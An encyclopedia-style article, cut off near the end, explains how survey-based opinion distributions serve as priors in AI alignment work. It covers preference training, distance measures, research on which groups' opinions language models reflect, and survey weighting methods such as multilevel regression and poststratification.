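# Value-distribution priors: using public opinion data to align AI systems with societal preferences

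## What is a value-distribution prior?

A value-distribution prior is an estimate of how values and opinions vary across a population, which an artificial intelligence (AI) system or its developers start from before they have evidence about a particular person or case. The estimate usually comes from surveys. Developers may use it to guess what a new user cares about, to correct for feedback from an unrepresentative group, or to see where the public disagrees about how a chatbot should behave.

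"Value-distribution prior" is not a settled term, and the idea appears under other names. Distributional alignment means making a model's spread of answers match the spread in a human group. Pluralistic alignment is the wider project of building systems that account for differing values. Opinion simulation means having a model answer surveys as people would, and collective alignment usually refers to consulting the public about a model's behaviour. The closest wording is in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), which treats a group's norms as a "prior over individual moral preferences".

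### Alignment, preferences and values

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system work in accordance with human intentions and values, roughly as Sorensen (2025) defines it in the dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*. Sorensen criticizes much of the field for assuming one uniform set of human values, and thinks the assumption is false, though it helped early research.

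Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers put it through preference training, which adjusts it using people's comparisons of its answers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a model to follow users' instructions. Second, raters (people whose judgements of model answers are used in training or evaluation) choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Third, an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well.

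The usual reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. With a gap of 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. With a gap of 1, the rater has a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring answer, and with a gap of 2, an 88% chance. If 60% of raters pick a cautious answer over a bold one, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and picked the cautious answer 60% of the time. One score per answer therefore cannot distinguish a divided population from a population of undecided people. This is part of Sorensen's objection that such methods fit an "average" preference and treat the variation between people as noise. Direct preference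 optimization (DPO), a later alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) points out that this saves memory and computation. However, DPO starts from the same formula, so it cannot make this distinction either.

A preference, in this setting, is a choice of one option over another. Opinions and values are harder to define. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, borrow their definitions from social science. An attitude is a lasting orientation towards some object, and an opinion is its visible expression, which polls can measure. Values are the ethical and cultural beliefs that guide behaviour across many objects, and they usually change more slowly. Somebody may value honesty,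 hold the opinion that chatbots flatter their users too much, and still prefer the more flattering of two answers. Yet most widely used AI systems are built on the assumption that a system which behaves in line with people's preferences will also behave in line with their values, according to a research brief from IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. Lambert also warns that "value" in reinforcement learning means a numerical estimate of future reward, unrelated to ethics, and that papers on RLHF use both senses without always saying which.

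An opinion distribution is the share of a population that gives each possible answer to a question. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives an example from the American Trends Panel, a standing survey of US adults by the Pew Research Center. The question was what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education, for the sake of future generations. Of those who answered, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said the government should not do it. Survey researchers estimate these shares from samples, which introduces some error.

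### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In statistics, a prior is the probability that somebody gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true. The posterior is the probability of the claim once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects them, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

P(claim | evidence) = P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence).

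A small invented example shows the rule at work. An assistant offers its users a cautious answer and a bold one, and they choose. In this population 60% of people are of type A and choose the cautious answer with probability 0.8. The other 40% are of type B and choose it with probability 0.3. A new user arrives about whom the assistant has no information, so its starting belief that the user is of type A is the population share, 0.60. The user chooses the cautious answer. Then

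P(A | cautious) = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80.

The 0.60 in the denominator is the expected share of cautious choices in the whole population. For the next choice, the posterior of 0.80 replaces the prior. If the user is cautious again, the probability of type A rises to 0.64 / 0.70, or about 0.91. This assumes that choices are independent given the user's type. The predicted probability that the next choice will be cautious rises more slowly, from 0.60 to 0.70 to 0.76, and can never exceed 0.8, because even people of type A are bold one time in five. If the user had started with a bold choice, the probability of type A would have dropped to 0.30.

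The prior matters most when the assistant has seen few of a user's choices. Suppose a poor survey had put type A at only 20%. One cautious choice would raise that to 0.40, a second to 0.64 and a third to 0.83, so the assistant needs a couple of extra observations to make up for the error. This is trivial with a user who makes hundreds of choices but matters a good deal with one who makes two. Before the first choice, the assistant has only the prior. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, call this the cold start problem, and describe the usual remedy as a statistical model of other people's choices on the same task. However, no amount of evidence can correct an estimate that gives a type of person a share of exactly zero, because Bayes' rule only multiplies that share.

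Real populations do not divide into two types, but survey data give the two-type example some support. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. It places respondents in a space of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, then uses a clustering procedure to sort them into five types. The rarest, labeled the "Dynamic Challenger", scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up about 10.5% of people. According to the paper, countries differ mainly in their mix of types, as the two-type example assumes. The same analysis finds that respondents form one broad, densely connected cloud, so the borders between types depend partly on the analyst's choices.

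Kim and colleagues instead do without types. They give each person a list of weights on abstract features of a moral dilemma, such as whether a potential victim is old, or a doctor. They assume that these weights follow a bell curve around the group's average. The centre of the curve is the group's norm, and its width shows how much members disagree. Correlations between the weights mean that evidence about a person's weight on one feature also helps estimate their weight on another. Updating works as it does with types A and B, but over a continuous range of possible people.

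### Four uses of the same distribution

So far the 60–40 split has served as a starting belief about one person. It has other uses, which writers on the subject do not always distinguish. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) draws the main distinction. A system that assists one person can learn from that person's own choices, but if it assists several people, somebody has to combine their preferences.

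One way to combine them is to weight the raters. Suppose that only 30% of a developer's raters are of type A and 70% are of type B. Their picks will favour the bold answer, since the expected share of cautious picks is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. If the developer knows that the true split is 60% type A and 40% type B, it can count each type A rater double (0.6 / 0.3) and each type B rater as a little over half (0.4 / 0.7). The cautious share then rises to 0.60, so the weighted majority favours the cautious answer.

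A developer can also aim to make the model's own answers match the distribution. Sorensen calls such a model "distributionally pluralistic", meaning that it is as likely to give a certain response as the reference population is. In the example, it would give the cautious answer 60% of the time and the bold one 40% of the time. This is clearly useful for testing a survey on simulated respondents, but people may not want it from an adviser. Sorensen accepts that such randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

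Finally, developers can use the distribution to inform written rules for how a model should behave. The distribution alone does not determine what those rules should be. If 60% of choices are cautious, one developer might write a rule that the assistant be cautious by default, while another might decide that the 40% minority is large enough for the assistant to present both answers every time.

Only the starting belief about a person is a prior in the strict Bayesian sense. There, 0.60 is the degree of belief that this particular user is type A, and each choice the user makes revises it. When the same number serves as a target, it describes a real division among many people, so one user's choices are no reason to change it. After two cautious choices, the Bayesian assistant has moved to 0.91, while the model that mirrors the population stays at 60–40. A rater's weight is a correction factor,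 and a poll result is one of several things a rule-writer considers. In these cases, "prior" just means a starting point. This looser usage is harmless as long as nobody claims Bayesian justification for a procedure that does not use Bayes' rule.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Matching a model to a population, or assessing how far it falls short, requires a measure of the distance between their answer distributions. The simplest is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two shares for each answer. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) equivalently describes it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister,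 Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) formally define distributional alignment as the average of this distance over survey questions and demographic groups, so a lower value means closer alignment.

Total variation has a blind spot, because it ignores the order of the answers. Take a three-point scale of agree, neutral and disagree, on which a population splits (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and two models that each miss by the same total variation:

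| Model's distribution | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Both models understate agreement by 30 points. The model in the upper row shifts those points to neutral, and the one in the lower row shifts them to disagreement, which most readers would call the worse mistake.

Wasserstein distance reflects this difference. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of people moved times the number of steps. Moving 0.3 of the population one step takes 0.3 units of work, and moving it two steps takes 0.6. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simpler formula for ordered answers, which adds up the gaps between the two distributions' running totals. The population's running totals are 0.5 and 0.8. The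 upper model's are 0.2 and 0.8, so the gaps are 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.3. The lower model's are 0.2 and 0.5, so the gaps are 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. The paper also combines Wasserstein distance in equal parts with Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure that ignores order.

Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) because survey answers typically have an order. They number the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, leave out refusals, and divide by the largest possible distance so that scores on scales of different lengths are comparable. With this convention, the distances in the table become 0.15 and 0.30. Figures from two papers are comparable only if both follow the same convention. The numbering also assumes that the step from "a top priority" to "important" is exactly as long as the step from "a lower priority"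 to "should not be done", and few respondents would say so with confidence. Some questions have answers with no order. Jo also works with the game show *Family Feud*, which asks for things like "something people read" besides books (49 of 100 people said magazines and 43 newspapers), and uses total variation for those questions instead.

On the education question, a model that always answered "a top priority" would agree with more Americans than a model that always gave any other answer. Its total variation distance from the public would still be about 0.46, and its Wasserstein distance about 0.62 steps, because it would never give the answers chosen by the other 46%.

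Meister and colleagues describe three ways to measure a model's distribution. A researcher can look up the probabilities the model gives to each answer letter, have it write a sequence of 30 sample answers, or ask it to state the percentages. These methods can give different results, so any distance calculated from the distribution is specific to both the model and the method used.

### Describing opinion and giving it authority

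Everything above concerns what people think and how closely a system's behaviour matches it. A survey can test the claim that sixty per cent of choices in a population are cautious, but no survey could establish that the assistant should therefore be cautious without a further premise about whose views count and for what. Lambert, writing about what people's choices reveal, cites Hume's guillotine, the principle that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". Kim and colleagues keep to this distinction when they infer a group's norms and explicitly leave aside how to combine them into decisions on everyone's behalf. Whether public opinion should determine what an AI system does is disputed.

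Polling alone does little to help citizens engage with a technology or with one another, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *What Do We Want From AI?*, which recommends combining it with other methods such as public forums. A model that reproduces a population's answers in proportion will also voice a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, a limitation that Sorensen acknowledges. Someone must also choose the population, and Sorensen leaves open which population to use for a chatbot with users all over the world.

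## Whose opinions do AI models express already?

Even if a developer never chooses a target population, a model's answers resemble some people's more than others', because the model learns from text and ratings that reflect the opinions of the people who produced them. Researchers look for this tilt by giving the model survey questions and comparing its answers with people's answers. They usually find one, but it is harder to tell how much of it comes from the model and how much from the test.

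### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Much of this work uses the method from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. Santurkar and colleagues posed these questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to predict internet text, and five had also been tuned on human feedback. The researchers calculated each model's opinion distribution from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, rescaled to sum to 1.

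They then compared it with the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 overlapping groups, such as Democrats, Mormons and people aged 65 or over. A model's representativeness for a group is

R = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)],

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the group's, and N is the number of possible answers. A score of 1 means a perfect match on every question. No model can reach 1 for all the groups, because they disagree with one another.

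Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The base models best matched moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's tuned models leaned towards liberals, graduates and the well-off. The base model ada scored 0.833 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.807 with those earning $100,000 or more. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF, matched the higher earners slightly better, scoring 0.708 with them and 0.692 with the lower earners. It also scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with the very conservative.

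The tuned model, text-davinci-003, scored lower with every group, even those it favoured, because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than among liberals. As with the question on education spending, a model that always gives a group's most common answer matches the group poorly.

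The favoured groups resemble the young, college-educated raters OpenAI described for an earlier model, almost none of whom were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues do not conclude that the raters caused the tilt, since OpenAI had not published who rated its production models. The tilt varied by topic, and text-davinci-003's answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group slightly improved its match with that group, but the gaps between groups remained.

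Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys. They found that models underrepresented the views of non-Western nations, according to the summary by Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*

### The answer-order objection

Language models' answers to survey questions can depend heavily on which letter labels each option. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions to 43 models from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey on matters such as sex, health insurance and employment. All the models showed a substantial bias related to the letter A, and small ones often picked A almost regardless of the question. Suppose a model picks A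 70% of the time whatever it stands for. The population it represents will then seem to be 70% male if "male" is listed first, and 70% female if "female" is. The remedy is to ask the question with the answers in every possible order and average the results, which here gives 50–50.

After this correction, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, regardless of the question or the model's size. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

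A model that gives every answer equally often will still seem to favour some groups. On a three-point scale, one group might split (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and another (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). By the formula above, a uniform model scores 0.95 with the first group and 0.70 with the second. If the second group's opinions were reversed, to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the model would still score 0.70. A uniform model's score therefore depends on how evenly a group's answers are spread, regardless of which side the group favours.

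Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew data. The poorest people gave the most evenly spread answers of any income group, as did moderates among political groups, and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. People aged 65 or over and the widowed gave some of the least even answers. OpinionQA had found that models matched the first set of groups well and the second badly. The pattern also appeared in the data behind GlobalOpinionQA, which cover about 2,300 questions and 60 countries.

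The census result alone would not be very damaging, since a model has no sex or health insurance and evenly spread answers are reasonable. The Pew result is more serious because it offers a simpler explanation of what the base models seemed to show. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with shuffled answers and reported that the results held, but shuffling removes the bias towards a letter, not the advantage that evenly divided groups have. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the shift towards liberal and wealthy groups after tuning is also an artefact. The evidence for this is weaker, as three of the largest tuned models did not fit the pattern before correction.

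The order of answer options still affects models' answers, although researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a pull towards later options. It found that reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and corrected for this by reversing the scale in half of the samples. According to *GYROval* (2026), neither telling a model that the options are in random order nor having it reason before it answers removes the bias. Shuffling the options is therefore the only workable remedy for models that researchers can reach only through a company's servers. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports that changing the question format can also completely reverse a ranking of models by alignment.

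*Polyglots or Multitudes?* tested more than thirty models in eight European languages while varying the order and labels of the answer options. Large tuned models were the most consistent overall, but their answers to some questions still varied, so high average consistency doesn't guarantee consistent answers to a particular question.

Results also depend on how researchers draw an answer from the model. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with World Values Survey respondents, using the average squared difference between answers. On this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. One Mistral model was 0.022 from the United States when it reasoned first and the researcher sampled many answers, but 0.188 away when the researcher took only the most probable text. So, depending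 on the method, the same model could resemble a Western country or be further from Americans than Iranians are. Even with reasoning and sampling, answers to different questions were linked much more rigidly than people's answers are.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked eight models to state what percentage would go to each answer on 144 World Values Survey questions, rather than using answer letters. They scored the results against 66 countries with the OpinionQA formula. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was not especially close to China. It scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt, and its pattern across countries was similar to GPT-4's.

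Liu and colleagues also compared each score with the score the average human distribution would get. This partly answers the objection about evenly divided groups, since a country near the middle of world opinion scores well on both. By this standard, DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as expected, some rich countries better than expected, and most others worse, including Chile, despite its high raw score. A model that states percentages may still be forecasting how people would answer rather than expressing a view of its own.

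In this study, using the survey's own translations instead of English brought models closer to the country in question in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837. Durmus and colleagues had earlier found no such benefit when they translated questions for Claude into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found that the moral judgements of the model they tested varied by language but did not preserve the differences between countries. Using 75 questions that appeared in three successive rounds of the survey, Liu and colleagues found that the models were closest to present-day respondents.

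Reward models matter here because they steer the training of other models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions and on PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. Each reward model scored every answer separately, so the order of the options could not bias it. Elle then converted the scores into shares by dividing e raised to each answer's score by the sum of that quantity over all the answers. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

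Overall agreement with people's opinions depended mostly on the reward model, and on PRISM the models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The models were much more consistent in which groups they matched best. On OpinionQA, their group rankings had an average correlation of 0.67, and of 0.91 for income groups. They best matched Southerners with less formal education, and people earning under $30,000 also ranked high. Prompting did not eliminate these differences between groups.

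This is nearly the reverse of what OpinionQA found for tuned language models, and it may have a mundane explanation. Reward scores that are close together produce a nearly even spread of answers, and low earners' answers to Pew are the most evenly spread of any income group's. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would predict that the seven models would agree on the ranking of groups even if they had learned nothing about anybody's opinions. Elle has ruled out answer order as an explanation, but the evenness of each group's answers could still account for part of the result.

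*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a Ghent University study, is the broadest recent comparison. It compares ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, from 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked each model 47 questions on values and opinions, 20 times each, let it answer in free text, and took its most common answer to each question. They left out eight questions that not every model answered. To score how closely a model matched a person on a question, they divided the gap between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1, so answers one step apart on a five-point scale score 0.8.

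Average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, and richer and better-educated people scored higher. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those who felt least comfortable. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and Swedes scored 0.0896 higher than Bulgarians. This last gap is the largest, at a little under half a step on a five-point scale. The sample is large enough for these differences to be real, but they are modest. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the religious gap may come partly from questions about gender equality and gay rights, on which most models either refused to answer or supported equal rights.

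The gaps between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted each country to the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other traits, so social make-up explains little of them. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, and country and social background together explained 28% to 43%. On 21 questions about abstract values, country mattered much less for most models. Which groups a developer finds a model neglects will therefore depend on what the developer counts as a value.

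The Ghent study kept the survey's scales as they were and did not vary the prompts, so it does not control for answer order. It does address a related problem, that a model answering in the middle of every scale will seem close to people with moderate views. The researchers compared their results with those of a hypothetical model that always picks the midpoint. They concluded that midpoint answers could not explain the main findings, but may matter for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which often chose the midpoint. These two models also had the highest average scores, so a high score in this study does not necessarily mean a model is representative.

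Pourdavood studied one model, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), more closely. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles, and Pourdavood wanted to know whether the resulting values belong to a particular culture. Pourdavood gave the model 55 World Values Survey items on which countries disagree most, five times each, with the original scales. Claude's answers correlated best with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Pakistan and Libya came last, below 0.3.

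On 31 of the 47 items with enough data, Claude's answer lay outside the range of all 90 countries. Asked how justifiable homosexuality is, it answered 10 out of 10 every time, while the highest national average was 9.02. These results are less dramatic than they sound because they compare a single respondent with averages. A country averages 10 only if everybody in it answers 10, so any person who picks the end of the scale falls outside the range too. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may inflate the result, and that training data may explain the profile as well as the constitution does. Claude's rigidity is harder to dismiss, since it gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 items, at a setting that allows a lot of randomness. In the Ghent study, Opus 4.7 tended to choose the midpoint, which suggests that one Claude model's profile may not carry over to the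 next, although the questions and prompts were different.

### From multiple choice to conversation

People rarely ask chatbots survey questions, such as how they would rate abortion from 1 to 10. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a skew in multiple-choice answers would also appear in dialogue, and later evidence is mixed.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested five families of small open models, before and after tuning. For short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each action came with a list of the values it served, so the choices implied a ranking of values. For long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those they ranked highest, and GPT-4o identified the values in each. The two rankings correlated only weakly, though tuning improved the match a little. Rankings from long answers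 of different lengths also agreed poorly, which suggests that the multiple-choice format is not the only cause of the mismatch. Small models may have no stable ranking of values. The order of arguments is also an indirect measure of what a model favours.

Pourdavood's results are more encouraging for surveys, because Claude's advice leaned the same way as its survey answers. Pourdavood also rewrote each of the 55 survey items as a request for advice, such as one from a parent whose son has just come out as gay. Claude itself rated the position that each reply implied, and a human who checked 40 of the ratings differed from them by less than 0.2 points on average. About 61% of replies gave several views but favoured one, 30% made a plain recommendation, and only 3.5% deferred to the user's own culture or values. Adding that the user was writing from one of 12 countries, such as Egypt or Japan,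 slightly changed the tone of the advice but barely changed its position.

This model's multiple-choice answers seem to predict the direction of its advice fairly well, at least on divisive subjects. They are worse at predicting how often it will take a position. When Pourdavood removed the instruction to complete a survey, refusals rose from 15% to 44%. On the 33 items that Claude answered both with and without that instruction, its answers were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98.

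Researchers can also study the values models express in real conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues identified 3,307 values in hundreds of thousands of exchanges with Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and found that the values expressed varied with context. Anthropic has since reduced such lists to a few scales, for example from emotional warmth to rigor, to compare its models. These studies come closer to what users encounter, but no survey has measured the same values in a population, so researchers cannot yet use them to tell whose opinions the models share.

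## How is a population's distribution of opinion estimated from surveys?

Survey results are estimates, although studies that compare AI models with the public treat them as the correct answer. Researchers question a few thousand people, who may differ from those who did not reply, and then adjust the results using census figures and other records. An error at any stage carries over into a prior that relies on the survey.

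### Probability and opt-in samples

In a probability sample, researchers select people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so they know each person's chance of selection. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, for instance through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys, and nobody knows how likely each person was to take part.

Pew's American Trends Panel, the source of the OpinionQA questions, is a probability sample. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), recruitment starts with letters to random addresses from a Postal Service list that covers 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, Pew selects the adult with the next birthday. 12% responded to the recruitment surveys, and 74% of the respondents Pew then invited to join agreed. About 40% of those who agreed were still active in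 August 2026, and 92% of the members sampled that month completed the survey. Multiplying these figures gives an overall response rate of 3%.

Randomly recruited samples still tend to be more accurate than opt-in samples. In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) compared three probability panels and three opt-in samples, each of about 5,000 US adults, against 28 benchmarks from government data, such as smoking and employment. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. For adults under 30, on the 25 benchmarks available, the average error was 3.6 points for the probability panels and 11.2 for the opt-in samples.

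The probability panels did badly on one benchmark, turnout in the 2020 presidential election. All three overestimated it by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point. Mercer and Lau attribute the error to an excess of politically and civically engaged people on the panels. This is a concern for a prior over values, because engaged people may well have different values from people who neither vote nor respond to survey invitations.

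Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* accepts that opt-in polls may match probability polls on common opinions, such as presidential approval, but warns against using them for rare views and behaviours. Roser (2026) gives an example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth", compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its own panel.

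Even a perfect random sample can differ from the population by chance. Pew's survey of August 2026 had 5,166 respondents and a margin of error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. For the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later, the margin was 7.5 points. These margins account only for chance in who was sampled, not for differences between people who respond and people who don't, or for the effects of a badly worded question.

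### Weighting and poststratification

Suppose that young people are 20% of a population but only 10% of a survey's respondents. In the survey, 70% of the young and 40% of everybody else support a proposed rule for chatbots. The raw estimate of support is

0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 40% = 43%.

Poststratification replaces the sample shares with the population shares:

0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 40% = 46%.

As with the reweighted raters earlier, each young respondent now counts twice and everybody else as 0.89 of a person. In general, researchers divide the population into cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree, and calculate

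ȳ_ps = Σⱼ (Nⱼ / N) ȳⱼ.

Here ȳ_ps is the poststratified estimate, Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j of the population, N is the total population size, and ȳⱼ is the average answer of the respondents in that cell. If support counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the average is the share in support. Repeating the calculation for every possible answer gives the full opinion distribution.

The method assumes that, within a cell, people who respond think like people who don't. Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, gives the error that remains when this is false:

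bias = Σⱼ (Nⱼ / N)(1 − ψⱼ)(R̄ⱼ − M̄ⱼ),

where ψⱼ is the share of cell j that responds, R̄ⱼ is the average answer of those who respond, and M̄ⱼ is the average answer that the others would have given. With a response rate of a few per cent, 1 − ψⱼ is close to 1, so nearly the whole difference between the two kinds of people ends up in the estimate.

Weighting can even make an estimate less accurate. Suppose that only 50% of the young people who ignored the survey support the rule, and that older people who ignored it support the rule at the same rate as those who answered. True support is then about 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 40% = 42%. The raw estimate of 43% was close because two errors nearly canceled out. The survey had too few young people, which lowered the estimate, and those who answered were more supportive than young people overall, which raised it. Weighting corrects only the first error,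 so it moves the estimate to 46%.

Pollsters usually guard against unrepresentative samples by weighting on more than age and sex. Pew also weights its panel to match the population on education, ethnicity, region, religion, party, internet use and volunteering. It now adjusts for turnout and vote choice in the 2024 election too, using official results and checking a national voter registry to confirm that panelists who say they voted did so. It then trims the largest and smallest 1% of weights so that a few unusual respondents cannot dominate the result.

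### Multilevel regression and poststratification

More variables mean more cells. Six age groups, two sexes, five levels of education, four ethnic groups and 50 states make 12,000 cells, more than twice the number of respondents in Pew's August survey. Most cells would be empty or hold one or two people, too few to reliably estimate the opinions of others like them.

Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) deals with this by first fitting a model that predicts opinion from personal characteristics. It then applies the poststratification formula to the model's predictions instead of the raw cell averages. For a yes-or-no question, a simple version with three characteristics is

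P(yᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β + a + b + c)),

a ~ N(0, σ²_age), b ~ N(0, σ²_edu), c ~ N(0, σ²_state).

Here yᵢ is 1 if respondent i supports the rule and 0 otherwise, β sets the general level of support, and a, b and c are adjustments for the respondent's age group, education and state. In the second line, the adjustments for each characteristic follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the σ² terms are the variances of those curves. The model estimates the variances from the data. If states hardly differ, σ²_state will be small and all the state adjustments will stay near zero.

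The effect is partial pooling, in which the estimate for each cell is a compromise between its own respondents and everybody else. It is easiest to see in a simplified model that Si describes, with one average per cell. Respondents in cell j have answers spread around a true cell average θⱼ with variance σⱼ², and the true cell averages are themselves spread around an overall average with variance σ_θ². The estimate for cell j is then approximately

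θ̃ⱼ = (ȳⱼ + δⱼ ȳₛ) / (1 + δⱼ), where δⱼ = σⱼ² / (nⱼ σ_θ²).

In this formula, ȳⱼ is the cell's average, ȳₛ is the average of the whole sample, nⱼ is the number of respondents in the cell, and δⱼ determines how far the estimate moves from the cell's average towards the sample average. δⱼ is close to 0 when a cell has many respondents, so the estimate stays near the cell's average, and large when the cell has very few, so the estimate is closer to the sample average. The MRP estimate for the population is Σⱼ (Nⱼ / N) θ̃ⱼ.

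Partial pooling adds some bias but greatly reduces random error. Si warns that it can pull estimates for small cells too far toward ȳₛ, which makes small groups look more typical than they are. Replacing ȳₛ with a prediction from the cell's characteristics addresses this, because the estimate for a cell with few respondents then draws mainly on similar cells. The bell curve over cells is a prior in the strict Bayesian sense and has the same form as the prior Kim and colleagues put over individuals.

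Kennedy and Gelman (2019), in *Know your population and know your model*, apply MRP to an online personality test taken by 8,665 American volunteers. The sample was 34% male, compared with 49% of the population, and 60% were aged 13 to 25, compared with 20% of the population. MRP can correct this sort of imbalance as long as the sample contains some people of every relevant kind, so it cannot estimate the opinions of the elderly from a sample of undergraduates. It also needs predictors closely related to the opinion being estimated, and Si notes that critics have found its accuracy varies a lot between applications.

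### The main survey programmes

The American Trends Panel covers only the United States, but it is surveyed frequently. The August 2026 survey was its 198th wave, with nearly all interviews conducted online, in English and Spanish. For other countries, AI researchers mostly use the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey, which run less often.

The World Values Survey interviews adults in private households, mostly face to face. In its seventh wave, national teams had to reach an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than 2 million inhabitants and 1,500 in very large or diverse ones. These sizes suit comparisons between countries, but a developer who wants the distribution of opinion across humanity must reweight the responses by population. Without reweighting, if each country supplied only its minimum sample, Andorra would count for two-thirds as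 much as China.

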